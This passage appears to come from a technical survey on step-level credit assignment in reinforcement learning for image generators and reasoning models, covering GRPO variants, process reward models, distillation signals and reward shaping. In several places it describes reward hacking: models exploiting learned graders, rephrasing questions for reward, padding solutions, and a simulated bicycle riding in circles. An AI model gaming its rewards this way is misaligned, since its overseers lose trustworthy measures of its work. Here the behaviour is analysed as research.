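where the mean and standard deviation cover every step of every picture in the group. With this joint normalization, a picture's advantages add up to the difference between its final reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Large gains also stay large. Normalizing each step separately gives a tiny late gain as much weight as a big early one, and in a direct comparison it learned more slowly, although both versions reached similar final rewards.

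If gains are usually large in early steps and small in late ones, joint normalization tends to give early steps positive advantages and late steps negative ones, regardless of the actions taken. Subtracting a running average of each step's gain should remove this noise, but it made no significant difference. Crediting each step with later gains as well, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, didn't help either. The bias from using only immediate gains may have been small in this test, or the noise from later gains may have cancelled the benefit of removing that bias.

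On 256 GenEval prompts, the average size of the gains was largest in the early steps and shrank towards the end. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* interprets this as a sign that early decisions about composition account for most of the improvement. But blurry early estimates would produce the same pattern, because their scores would rise as they became sharper. The experiment by He and colleagues, which randomized one step at a time, is better evidence that early steps matter most.

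The theoretical case for pursuing immediate gains is also incomplete. The proof shows that this is nearly optimal if steps never lower the reward and the gains diminish in a certain way, but in practice scores often dip and recover. In one example, two images both finished near 0.90 after dipping at different steps.

The main experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten denoising steps in four settings: PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward on GenEval prompts, and PickScore on its own prompts. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster than Flow-GRPO in all four and led clearly in three, measured by either training steps or elapsed time.

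Models trained on PickScore were then tested on GenEval, which had not been used as their reward. Without guidance, both methods scored 0.60, up from 0.28 before training. Guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, so that pictures follow the prompt more closely. With guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68, up from 0.63. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO's lead came mostly from counting (0.70 against 0.64), position (0.29 against 0.24) and drawing two objects (0.85 against 0.82). Using gains therefore speeds up learning more clearly than it improves the finished model.

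The longer runs had more impressive results but are weaker evidence. After 400 GPU-hours with GenEval as the reward, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reached 0.87 and Flow-GRPO reached 0.72. But Liu and colleagues got 0.95 from Flow-GRPO on the same benchmark, so the 0.72 run was far below what the method can do. When trained to render text in images, Flow-GRPO became unstable after about 500 steps, while Stepwise-Flow-GRPO kept improving. Liu and colleagues had trained Flow-GRPO successfully on a similar task, so the settings may have caused the instability.

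The five substeps add about 50 network passes to a ten-step image. They can run in parallel, so the time increases less than the number of passes does. The table gives seconds per round of training.

| Reward model | Generation, Flow-GRPO | Generation, Stepwise | Scoring, Flow-GRPO | Scoring, Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 13.7 | 24.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| ImageReward | 7.9 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 8.2 |
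| UnifiedReward | 56.0 | 136.1 | 48.8 | 114.6 |

Generation took 1.8 times as long with PickScore, 2.4 times with UnifiedReward and 3.8 times with ImageReward. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO reportedly still reached a given reward 20% to 40% sooner, because it needed only a third to half as many rounds. Fewer substeps might save time, but the evidence on whether they work as well is conflicting. The paper describes the signal from one to three substeps as noisy and harmful, yet its comparison of two, five and eight substeps found little difference.

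The same work also improved the sampler. When sampling takes only ten steps, Flow-GRPO's way of adding noise leaves slightly too much in the picture, which makes the reward less reliable. The new sampler mixes the predicted picture, the predicted noise and fresh noise in proportions that keep the total noise at the intended level. Both methods learned faster with it, and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO remained ahead.

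### DenseGRPO

*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores each noisy image by first completing it deterministically through all its remaining steps. It also normalizes the reward gains at each step separately across the group, which can cancel real differences between images. Suppose a group has two images. Image A gains 0.50 in an early step and 0.01 in a late one, while image B gains 0.10 and 0.02. After normalization, A's advantages are +1 and −1, and B's are −1 and +1. Both total zero, although A gained 0.51 overall and B gained only 0.12.

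At the noise level Flow-GRPO usually uses for exploration, every sampled picture had a negative gain at the ninth of ten steps. Exact advantages can't all be negative, so the deterministic completions overestimated the reward that the noisy sampler achieved. Comparing pictures within a group cancels a drop in reward that they all share, but it doesn't repair pictures damaged by too much noise. Lowering the noise balanced positive and negative gains better in the late steps but reduced variety in the early ones.

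Deng and colleagues therefore set a separate noise level for each step before training. They sample a batch of pictures and count the positive and negative gains at every step. If the two counts differ by less than two, they raise that step's noise level by 0.01; otherwise they lower it by 0.01. They repeat this many times, then keep the levels fixed during training.

The table compares DenseGRPO with Flow-GRPO and with a version of CoCA, which divides the final reward among the steps according to how similar the noisy images are. The last two columns show image quality measured by DeQA, which was not part of the reward.

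| Task | Flow-GRPO | CoCA | DenseGRPO | DeQA, Flow-GRPO | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, counts and positions (GenEval) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Text in pictures | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | 23.31 | 23.63 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

DenseGRPO achieved the highest reward on every task, with a large lead on PickScore. Other preference measures also improved on that task, with the aesthetic score rising from 5.92 under Flow-GRPO to 6.35 and ImageReward from 1.28 to 1.41. But DeQA fell on all three tasks, and Deng and colleagues suggest that a more precise signal may make it easier for the model to overfit the reward. DenseGRPO's models also moved slightly further from the original model than Flow-GRPO's did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

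Further tests with PickScore examined the parts of the method separately. DenseGRPO still beat Flow-GRPO when all steps had the same noise level. A version that weighted each step by the score after it, without subtracting the score before it, also beat Flow-GRPO. We would expect this if the earlier score is only a baseline.

The quality of the clean-image estimate mattered most. With a one-step estimate, DenseGRPO did worse than Flow-GRPO, which gives every step the same final reward. VAPO with weakened critics likewise did worse than a shared final reward. Two steps worked better than one, and completing all the remaining steps worked best. Twenty rounds of training took 11 GPU-hours with one step, 13 with two and 19 with all of them, but completing all the steps was still ahead after equal GPU time.

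Deng and colleagues checked that the scores of completed pictures were close to the final rewards and ranked different pictures consistently from step to step. This is encouraging, but the VinePPO experiments with a critic showed that good predictions of the final reward don't guarantee accurate gains between steps.

### Scoring the noisy image directly

Another option is to train a scorer that takes the noisy image as input. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) joins the early layers of an image generator, which can already handle noise, to the later layers of a reward model. The combined network, StitchVM, learns to predict from a noisy picture the score the original reward model would give the clean version. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average score of the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. For the two-faced portrait, that average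 would be 1 instead of 0.2.

Training StitchVM took about 10 GPU-hours for each of several reward models. When half of the mixture was noise, a version built from the preference model HPSv3 picked people's preferred picture 84.5% of the time, close to the original's 85.5% on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell to 75.7% at 90% noise. Scoring unfinished pictures also allows generation to stop early during training, which reduced training with the DiffusionNFT method from 191.5 to 84.7 GPU-hours with almost no change in its scores. However, StitchVM learns from noise added to existing pictures, so its average matches the value function only while the generator produces pictures similar to those. It may therefore become less accurate as reinforcement learning changes the generator.

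*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) avoids this by training a critic, built from the image generator itself, on the current model's noisy images and their final rewards. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with this critic reached an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.391, compared with 0.378 for GRPO, which has no critic, and 0.332 to 0.361 for critics that judged reconstructed clean images. A reconstruction-based critic can thus score lower than using no critic, as DenseGRPO did with one-step estimates. On the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the new critic's lead over GRPO was only 0.364 to 0.360.

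Holderrieth and colleagues keep the ordinary reward model but reduce the computation that rollouts need. They train a network to turn a noisy picture into a random possible finished one in a single pass. Scoring several of these finished pictures and combining the scores gives an estimate that approaches the correct value as the number of pictures grows. Their value function is the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, which gives extra weight to high-scoring outcomes, but it would also be 1 for the portrait.

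### Credit by image region

A denoising step changes the whole picture at once, so even an exact gain doesn't show which part of the picture produced it. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit by region. Many image generators process a picture as a grid of patches, and the log-probability of a denoising step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its patches. SGA-Flow-GRPO computes and clips a separate probability ratio for each patch, then multiplies the picture's advantage by that patch's weight, which is between 0 and 1.

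The weights come from the gradient of the reward with respect to the finished image. Regions with large gradients get less credit, because Yang and colleagues found that these were often background areas unrelated to the prompt. To keep a few extreme gradients from dominating, they measure each gradient's distance from the median and divide by the typical distance. GenEval has no usable gradient, so they use gradients from PickScore and ImageReward even when GenEval is the only reward.

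SGA-Flow-GRPO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 after 1,800 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 after 4,800. Most of the speedup came from the separate probability ratios, while the region weights mainly raised the final score. The weights are a rough guide to credit because a gradient measures how much a small change to a region would affect the reward, not how much the region has already contributed.

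## Training a model to grade reasoning steps

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. It is usually a language model trained on labeled partial solutions to output a verdict at the end of each step. Depending on the labels, a PRM may predict whether the step is correct, how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that point, or how much the step changed that likelihood. The table compares these three targets for an invented solution that starts with a 0.5 chance of success.

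| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Makes a helpful substitution | Yes | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Expands brackets that were better left alone | Yes | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Names the wrong theorem but uses the right formula | No | 0.6 | 0 |
| Drops a minus sign | No | 0.1 | −0.5 |

If a grader is trained to predict whether each step is correct, a step that restates the problem scores as well as a helpful substitution. If it is trained to predict the chance of reaching the right answer, a step that names the wrong theorem can score higher than the restatement, but only because an earlier step had already raised that chance. Correctness depends only on the step and the text before it, while the chance of success and the change in that chance also depend on which model finishes the solution.

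The chance of success is the value function, so a process reward model (PRM) that predicts it for the current policy makes the same prediction as a critic. The change in this chance from before a step to after it is the step's advantage. Engineers usually train a PRM before reinforcement learning and then leave it fixed, while a critic keeps learning from the policy's latest outputs.

Some labels combine these targets. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step is good if it is correct, easy to verify, fits the context and takes a reasonable direction, even one that later fails. A correct step that adds little is OK, and one that takes extensive effort to verify is bad. Such labels record whether a step looks like progress to a reader, which may differ from whether it raised the chance of success.

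### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K. It measures two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The reasoning error is the share of solutions with a right answer in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

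They also trained two graders that evaluate a solution after every step. The outcome-trained grader's label at each step was whether the solution's final answer was right, so it learned to predict the chance of success. For the step-trained grader, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and the mistake and all later steps were labeled incorrect.

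The reinforcement learning method was expert iteration, in which the model generates many samples and then learns to imitate the best ones. The outcome-trained grader picked the best of 96 complete solutions. With the step-trained grader, the model wrote 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a grader chose the answer.

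| Training | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
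| Reinforcement learning with outcome-trained grader | Same grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome-trained grader | Same grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step-trained grader | Same grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained only on final answers got almost as many problems right as models trained to imitate human solutions, but their reasoning was faulty much more often. One solution stated that there are "2 days in a day" but still correctly found that a character uses 12 face masks every two days. A reward based only on the final answer does not discourage such a step.

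The choice between the two graders made little difference. The gap between their reasoning error rates, 3.4% and 3.8%, is well within the disagreement between raters. The rates are 0% and 0.5% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and 6.8% and 7.1% if one rater is enough. The experiment was also a weak test of step labels, because there were so few that Uesato and colleagues started the step-trained grader from the outcome-trained one.

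The outcome-trained grader agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer, so the grader learned to check the reasoning. Part of the gap would arise even with perfect predictions. If a solution goes wrong at the sixth step, the outcome data label the first five steps as failures too, although the error has not yet appeared. Uesato and colleagues also warn that wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in mathematics. Where bad behaviour helps to get a good result, training on results does not teach a grader to mark that behaviour as wrong.

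### Choosing among finished answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) collected far more step labels and used harder problems. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. Correct steps were positive if they made progress and neutral if they didn't. The labellers saw the right final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one approach.

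For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first mistake in a solution. They mainly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each contained at least one error the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation, labelling was about 2.6 times as efficient when solutions were chosen this way rather than at random.

Lightman and colleagues compared whole solutions by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. They counted neutral steps as correct, so the score did not distinguish correctness from progress. Taking the lowest step probability instead of the product, or counting neutral steps as incorrect, changed the result by less than one percentage point.

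In the main test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and a grader chose one solution per problem. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the final-answer grader 63.8%, and the majority vote 61.3%.

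The two graders in the main test had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small graders on identical sets of solutions. Step labels worked better than final-answer labels at every dataset size. They also worked better than a single verdict from the large PRM on the whole solution, which rejects solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. This is strong evidence that the location of the first error is useful information. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues had too few step labels to find this advantage.

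None of these experiments trained the generator against the grader. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning and measured only how well the PRM chose among finished answers. This is easier because the generator stays the same and keeps making the kinds of mistakes the PRM was trained on. Reinforcement learning would lead the generator to produce more solutions that the PRM scores highly, including those with errors the PRM misses, such as the subtle counting mistakes it sometimes missed here. Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding reasoning that people endorse is safer than rewarding results, but testing selection alone can't show whether this holds when a model is trained on the scores.

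### Labels without annotators

Human labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can solve. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with sampled completions. For every step in a solution, a model with 7 billion parameters finished the solution eight times from that point, and a program checked the answers. The step's soft label is the share of completions that were right, and its hard label is 1 if any were right and 0 otherwise.

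These are labels for the chance of success, and the hard label distorts it. If one completion is right with probability V, the average hard label is

$$1-(1-V)^8$$

This probability is 0.996 for V = 0.5 and 0.57 for V = 0.1. In the invented solution, the step that drops the minus sign would still get a good label more than half the time, and the fall from 0.8 to 0.6 caused by expanding the brackets would almost never change the label. Wang and colleagues nevertheless used the hard labels, because a language model can learn them by predicting one of two special words, without a change to its design.

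They then used the PRM for selecting solutions and for training. When it chose among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it raised LLaMA2-70B's accuracy to 44.5%, compared with 40.4% for an outcome-trained grader. For training, they applied PPO with a reward at the end of every step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and test | Before | PPO, outcome-trained grader | PPO, Math-Shepherd |
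|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Training with step rewards scored 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than training with a final score. A learned grader also produced the final score, although a program could have checked the answers during training.

*LeanPRM* (2026) describes *OmegaPRM* as using tree search to collect labels from completions at a larger scale. These labels still measure the chance of success under whichever model completes the solution.

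Formal proof checkers can label directly whether a step is correct. *LeanPRM* uses step labels from Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language, to train a grader that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. Another recent grader learns from formal reasoning labelled by the programs Z3 and Isabelle. These labels don't depend on whether a model finishes the proof, but a formal version of a step is useful only if it means the same as the prose.

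A grader can also write out its reasons before it gives a verdict, as GenPRM does. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies this to models that search documents while they reason. Their steps can be logically sound but unsupported by the retrieved text, so the grader has to check both logic and support. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such graders take a lot of compute to run and are complicated to train.

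Every PRM is itself a trained model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using one brings back a weakness that automatic answer checking had removed, because the model being trained can learn to get high scores from a learned grader more easily than it can learn to pass an exact check. The paper proposes checking intermediate steps with a program instead, using the declared types of each operation's inputs and outputs. This avoids the PRM's grading errors, but only for properties that a program can check.

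### Progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure the change in the chance of success. They observe that earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on final scores by only 1% to 2% in reinforcement learning. Their method measures progress under a separate model called the prover. In the policy gradient, each step gets the weight

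$$\Psi_t = Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here Q^π is the policy's chance of success after the step, and A^μ is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success. The constant α sets the weight on A^μ.

The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same, both terms contain the policy's own advantage, and the average update is the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + α. Setlur and colleagues conclude that VinePPO, which uses the policy's own advantages, should gain much less than their method. But their theory and toy problem assume exact advantages, so neither includes the noise reduction that VinePPO is designed to achieve.

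A prover is also useless if it is so strong that it succeeds from almost any point, or so weak that it almost always fails, because its chance of success then hardly changes from step to step. Setlur and colleagues suggest starting with a best-of-K prover, which samples K completions from the policy and succeeds if any of them is right. Its chance of success is 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the policy's chance of success with a single completion. The hard labels in Math-Shepherd record whether any of eight completions is right, so they measure the success of a best-of-8 prover.

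The table shows how much progress three provers would register for two steps.

| Policy's chance before and after | Policy itself | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Either prover makes it easier to see progress on a hard problem, but the stronger one hides progress on an easier problem. Setlur and colleagues prove that a prover helps more the more its advantages differ between the policy's possible steps, as long as its ranking of those steps doesn't conflict too much with the policy's. A weak model can meet these conditions, so it can help train a stronger one.

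Their experiments used Gemma models on MATH. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards gave models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about 7 points more accuracy than final scores alone, and matched their accuracy in about a sixth of the training steps. The best prover for both was the original 2-billion-parameter model, even though both policies soon surpassed it. After training with progress rewards, the smaller model was also more likely to solve a problem at least once in up to 128 attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained on final scores alone did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, apparently because its solutions had become too alike.

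The sixfold saving excludes the computation used to label the grader's training data. For each model, Setlur and colleagues generated 20 completions for each of more than 300,000 partial solutions, or over 6 million completions. The reinforcement learning run for the smaller model used 320,000 solutions, in 10,000 batches of 32. Many of the completions were shorter than a full solution, but collecting the labels must still have taken far more generation than the run. The method saves computation overall only if many runs share the same grader.

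Progress rewards also change what the model is trained to do, because the formula credits each step only with its own advantage. They wouldn't if each step also received credit for all later advantages. Suppose one step leaves both the policy and the prover with a 0.5 chance of reaching a correct answer, and an alternative leaves the policy with 0.4 and the prover with 0.8. With α = 3, which worked best for the larger model, the alternative gets a weight 0.8 higher. Training therefore favours the step from which the current policy is less likely to succeed. This is deliberate, since the policy may learn to succeed from that step, but if it doesn't, its final answers get worse.

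When the reward for each step was a strong prover's chance of success after that step, the model learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a useless step, so every rephrasing earned a high score. Rewarding the change in the prover's chance of success would have given each rephrasing a score of zero.

Zhang and colleagues also reward changes in a probability, but theirs can never rise. Their grader estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the first to go wrong if all earlier steps were right. The probability that the solution is still sound after step t, and the reward for that step, are

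$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k), \qquad r_t = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1} = \log(1-h_t)$$

If three steps have error probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.6, the solution has a 0.37 chance of being sound, and the rewards are −0.05, −0.02 and −0.92. Even a helpful step can earn at most zero, so the reward measures correctness rather than progress as Setlur and colleagues define it. Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, but the step rewards add up to log S for the finished solution. This total differs between answers, so it can favor some answers over others, and it replaces the answer checker with the grader's own estimate of soundness.

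Zhang and colleagues used this grader with Qwen2.5-Math-7B to guide beam search, which generates solutions step by step and keeps only the most promising ones. Starting from 100 candidates, the search solved 64.1% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 60.1% when guided by an ordinary PRM and 60.7% when guided by an outcome-trained grader. Training the new grader required estimating where each wrong solution first went wrong, and Math-Shepherd's automatic labels provided those estimates.

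### Step scores learned from final answers

Other graders need only the final result of each training solution. PRIME gets its step scores from two language models, a grader π_φ and a fixed reference model π_ref. The score of a whole answer y is

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where β is a constant. Training raises this score for answers that are right and lowers it for answers that are wrong. The score splits into a sum over tokens, and each token's term serves as its reward. If the grader gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the token earns β log 3, or about 1.1β.

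The running total of these rewards behaves like a value function. Suppose the reference model completes an unfinished answer in every possible way. Then the total so far satisfies

$$\sum_{i<t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,s_t\right]$$

This follows because e^{r/β} is the grader's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's. For the remaining tokens, the average of this ratio over the reference model's completions is the sum of the grader's probabilities for those completions, which is 1. Each token's reward is therefore the change in a kind of value that gives extra weight to high-scoring completions.

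The equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it isn't evidence that the token rewards are accurate. The value also assumes that the reference model will finish the answer, although the policy in training may by then write quite differently. PRIME's practical advantage is that the grader can keep learning during reinforcement learning, because the policy's own outputs and their final results supply the labels.

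The log-ratio model has done poorly as a fixed grader. In Zhang and colleagues' beam search with 100 candidates, it reached 52.6%, about 8 points below the outcome-trained grader. This result doesn't show how well the model works in PRIME, where it trains alongside the policy and the final reward is also available.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, start from the principle that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. Their grader estimates p_t, the probability that the solution contains an error by the end of step t. A weighted average then combines the estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

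$$\hat p = \sum_{t} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\tau}}$$

Training compares this prediction with whether the final answer was wrong. Steps that look more suspicious get more weight, so their scores change more in response to the result. The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favour suspicious steps.

Jia and colleagues tried using only the highest p_t, which seems a more direct way to apply the principle. The grader learned to judge the solution only after the last step, when all the evidence is available, and gave meaningless scores before that. The weighted average prevents this by giving every step some influence.

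The grader was tested on ProcessBench, where it must find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score combines accuracy on wrong solutions with accuracy on right ones. All the graders in the table were trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the Math-Shepherd solutions. The last column shows the average accuracy when each grader chooses among 8, 32 or 64 solutions from three other models, compared with 50.2 for a majority vote.

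| Grader | Source of labels | ProcessBench | Choosing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Sampled completions | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Log ratio, as in PRIME | Final answers | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| PQM | Ranking of steps around an estimated first error | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| Weakest link | Final answers | 40.2 | 55.2 |

The weakest-link grader found errors better than Math-Shepherd and didn't require computation for sampling completions. Jia and colleagues attribute its better accuracy to the difference between a step's correctness and its chance of leading to success. A score based on completions depends on what happens after the step, which makes the error harder to locate.

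The lead over PQM is less certain. Jia and colleagues chose τ using the MATH part of ProcessBench, and without that part the averages are 37.3 and 36.2. PQM also did better on the two sets of olympiad-level problems.

With the chosen value, τ = 1, the method is much less like a weakest-link rule than its name suggests. Since every p_t lies between 0 and 1, no step can have more than 2.7 times the weight of another. If three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the combined prediction is 0.54, closer to the plain average of 0.4 than to the maximum. With τ = 0.2, it would be 0.87. Jia and colleagues prove that the method can recover the correct step labels, but only if τ is small enough. When they trained on PRM800K, τ = 0.2 worked best, and the resulting grader performed nearly as well as one trained on the human step labels.

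In that experiment, however, the label for each whole solution came from its human step labels. With ordinary final-answer labels, a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning is labeled sound, so under the weakest-link principle the grader learns to treat the faulty steps as sound too. Jia and colleagues did not use their grader for reinforcement learning. PURE, the method from *Stop Summation*, applies a similar minimum rule to the credit the policy receives.

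### Grading an agent's actions

Labeling an agent's action as correct or incorrect often makes little sense. For example, an agent that searches a folder and doesn't find the file it needs has made no mistake, and knowing where the file isn't may help. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the quality of an action therefore has to be estimated from the eventual outcome.

According to Wang and colleagues, who developed Self-Guide, AgentPRM (Xi and colleagues, 2025) scores actions by their promise and their progress towards the goal. Promise corresponds to the chance of success after an action, and progress to the change in that chance. An action can score high on one and low on the other. For example, an agent that has almost finished booking a flight may take a pointless action with high promise and no progress, while one that is lost may make great progress by finding the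 right website, even though its chance of success is still low.

Math-Shepherd's labelling method would require restoring the environment and finishing the task several times after every action. AgentPRM instead uses temporal-difference learning, which needs only complete runs but has the same bootstrapping errors as a critic. A 2025 framework by Choudhury still builds its training targets from Monte Carlo rollouts.

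A grader that scores an action before the environment responds can average over chance events such as a server failure. Zhang applies the same caution to process reward models (PRMs) as to judgments made in hindsight. Checking their scores against real continuations is harder for agents than for mathematics.

### Token-level signals from a teacher

A dense signal doesn't have to come from a grader. In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and another model, called the teacher, computes how probable it would have made each of the student's tokens. The signal for token a_t is

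$$d_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The signal d_t is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to choose that token. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The signals are +0.41 and −1.39. Their average under the student's probabilities is −0.31, which is minus the student's KL divergence from the teacher. Training with d_t as the weight Ψ_t reduces this divergence at every position the student reaches. Ordinary distillation uses the teacher's texts, so it doesn't train the student to recover from its own mistakes.

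Unlike a reward, which favours any answer that scores well, the distillation signal favours the teacher's choices, whether or not they lead to a right answer. A correct step that the teacher would rarely take gets a negative signal. After the student makes an error, the teacher may also assign high probability to tokens that continue from it, so those tokens get positive signals even though the solution is bound to fail.

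On the other hand, the average signal is at most zero and reaches zero only when the two models' probabilities match, so the student can't raise it without limit. This prevents the usual form of reward exploitation, in which the score keeps rising as the outputs get worse, but the student still copies the teacher's faults. Setlur and colleagues note that distillation usually keeps the student at or below the teacher's level, whereas a weak prover can improve a stronger policy because it only needs to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

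Self-distillation, which researchers explored in 2025 and 2026, uses the same model as both student and teacher, but gives the teacher feedback, such as an error message, a failed test or a correct solution. Comparing the two sets of token probabilities can turn a single piece of feedback into a different signal for every token. Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.5 to dividing by 7, while the teacher, given the failed test, assigns it only 0.05. The tokens for that step get a total signal of log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get almost none.

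For a model with consistent probabilities, the Bayes's rule formula for judging actions in hindsight also applies here. If the feedback is only that the answer was right, the signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success after the token to the chance before it. The model would then estimate progress without a separate grader or new rollouts.

Real language models don't follow Bayes's rule this exactly. A model that sees the correct solution may give high probability to stating the answer at once, and a student trained to imitate it learns to guess answers it can't yet derive. Feedback that identifies an error without revealing the answer avoids this problem, but the quality of the training signal then depends on how well the model traces the error to the step that caused it.

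## Turning step scores into a training signal

The rule for converting step scores into rewards can determine which of two solutions a model learns to write. Suppose a process reward model gives each reasoning step a score between 0 and 1. A concise solution has three steps that score 0.9 each, and a padded one has ten steps that score 0.6 each. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the concise solution gets 2.7 and the padded one gets 6.0, so training favours padding. If the reward is the lowest score in the solution, the concise one gets the higher reward, 0.9 compared with 0.6.

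A method can also reward each step's gain in score. This requires a score for the problem before any steps are taken, which is 0.5 in the table below. The last row shows a solution with a bad mistake in the middle.

| Step scores | Sum | Lowest score | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| 0.6, ten times | 6.0 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 | +0.4 |

Rewarding gains removes the incentive to pad, but the total depends only on the first and last scores, so the solution with the mistake gets the same total as the sound one. Whether this is a fault depends on what the PRM measures. If the score is the chance of success, a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 means the model recovered from its mistake, and the last step deserves the credit. If the score is the correctness of each step, the last step receives +0.7 just for being right after a wrong one. Using the lowest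 score as the reward suits a PRM that measures correctness, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof, but it gives no credit for a recovery.

### The bicycle experiment

Adding up rewards for apparent progress caused trouble long before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

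Suppose a simpler task deducts 1 point for every move and awards 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, we add a bonus of 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. A program that repeats this for long enough scores more than one that goes straight to the goal. If we also deduct 3 points for each move away from the goal, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

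### Potential-based shaping

This remedy is an example of the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, which rewards each step for the change in a potential Φ:

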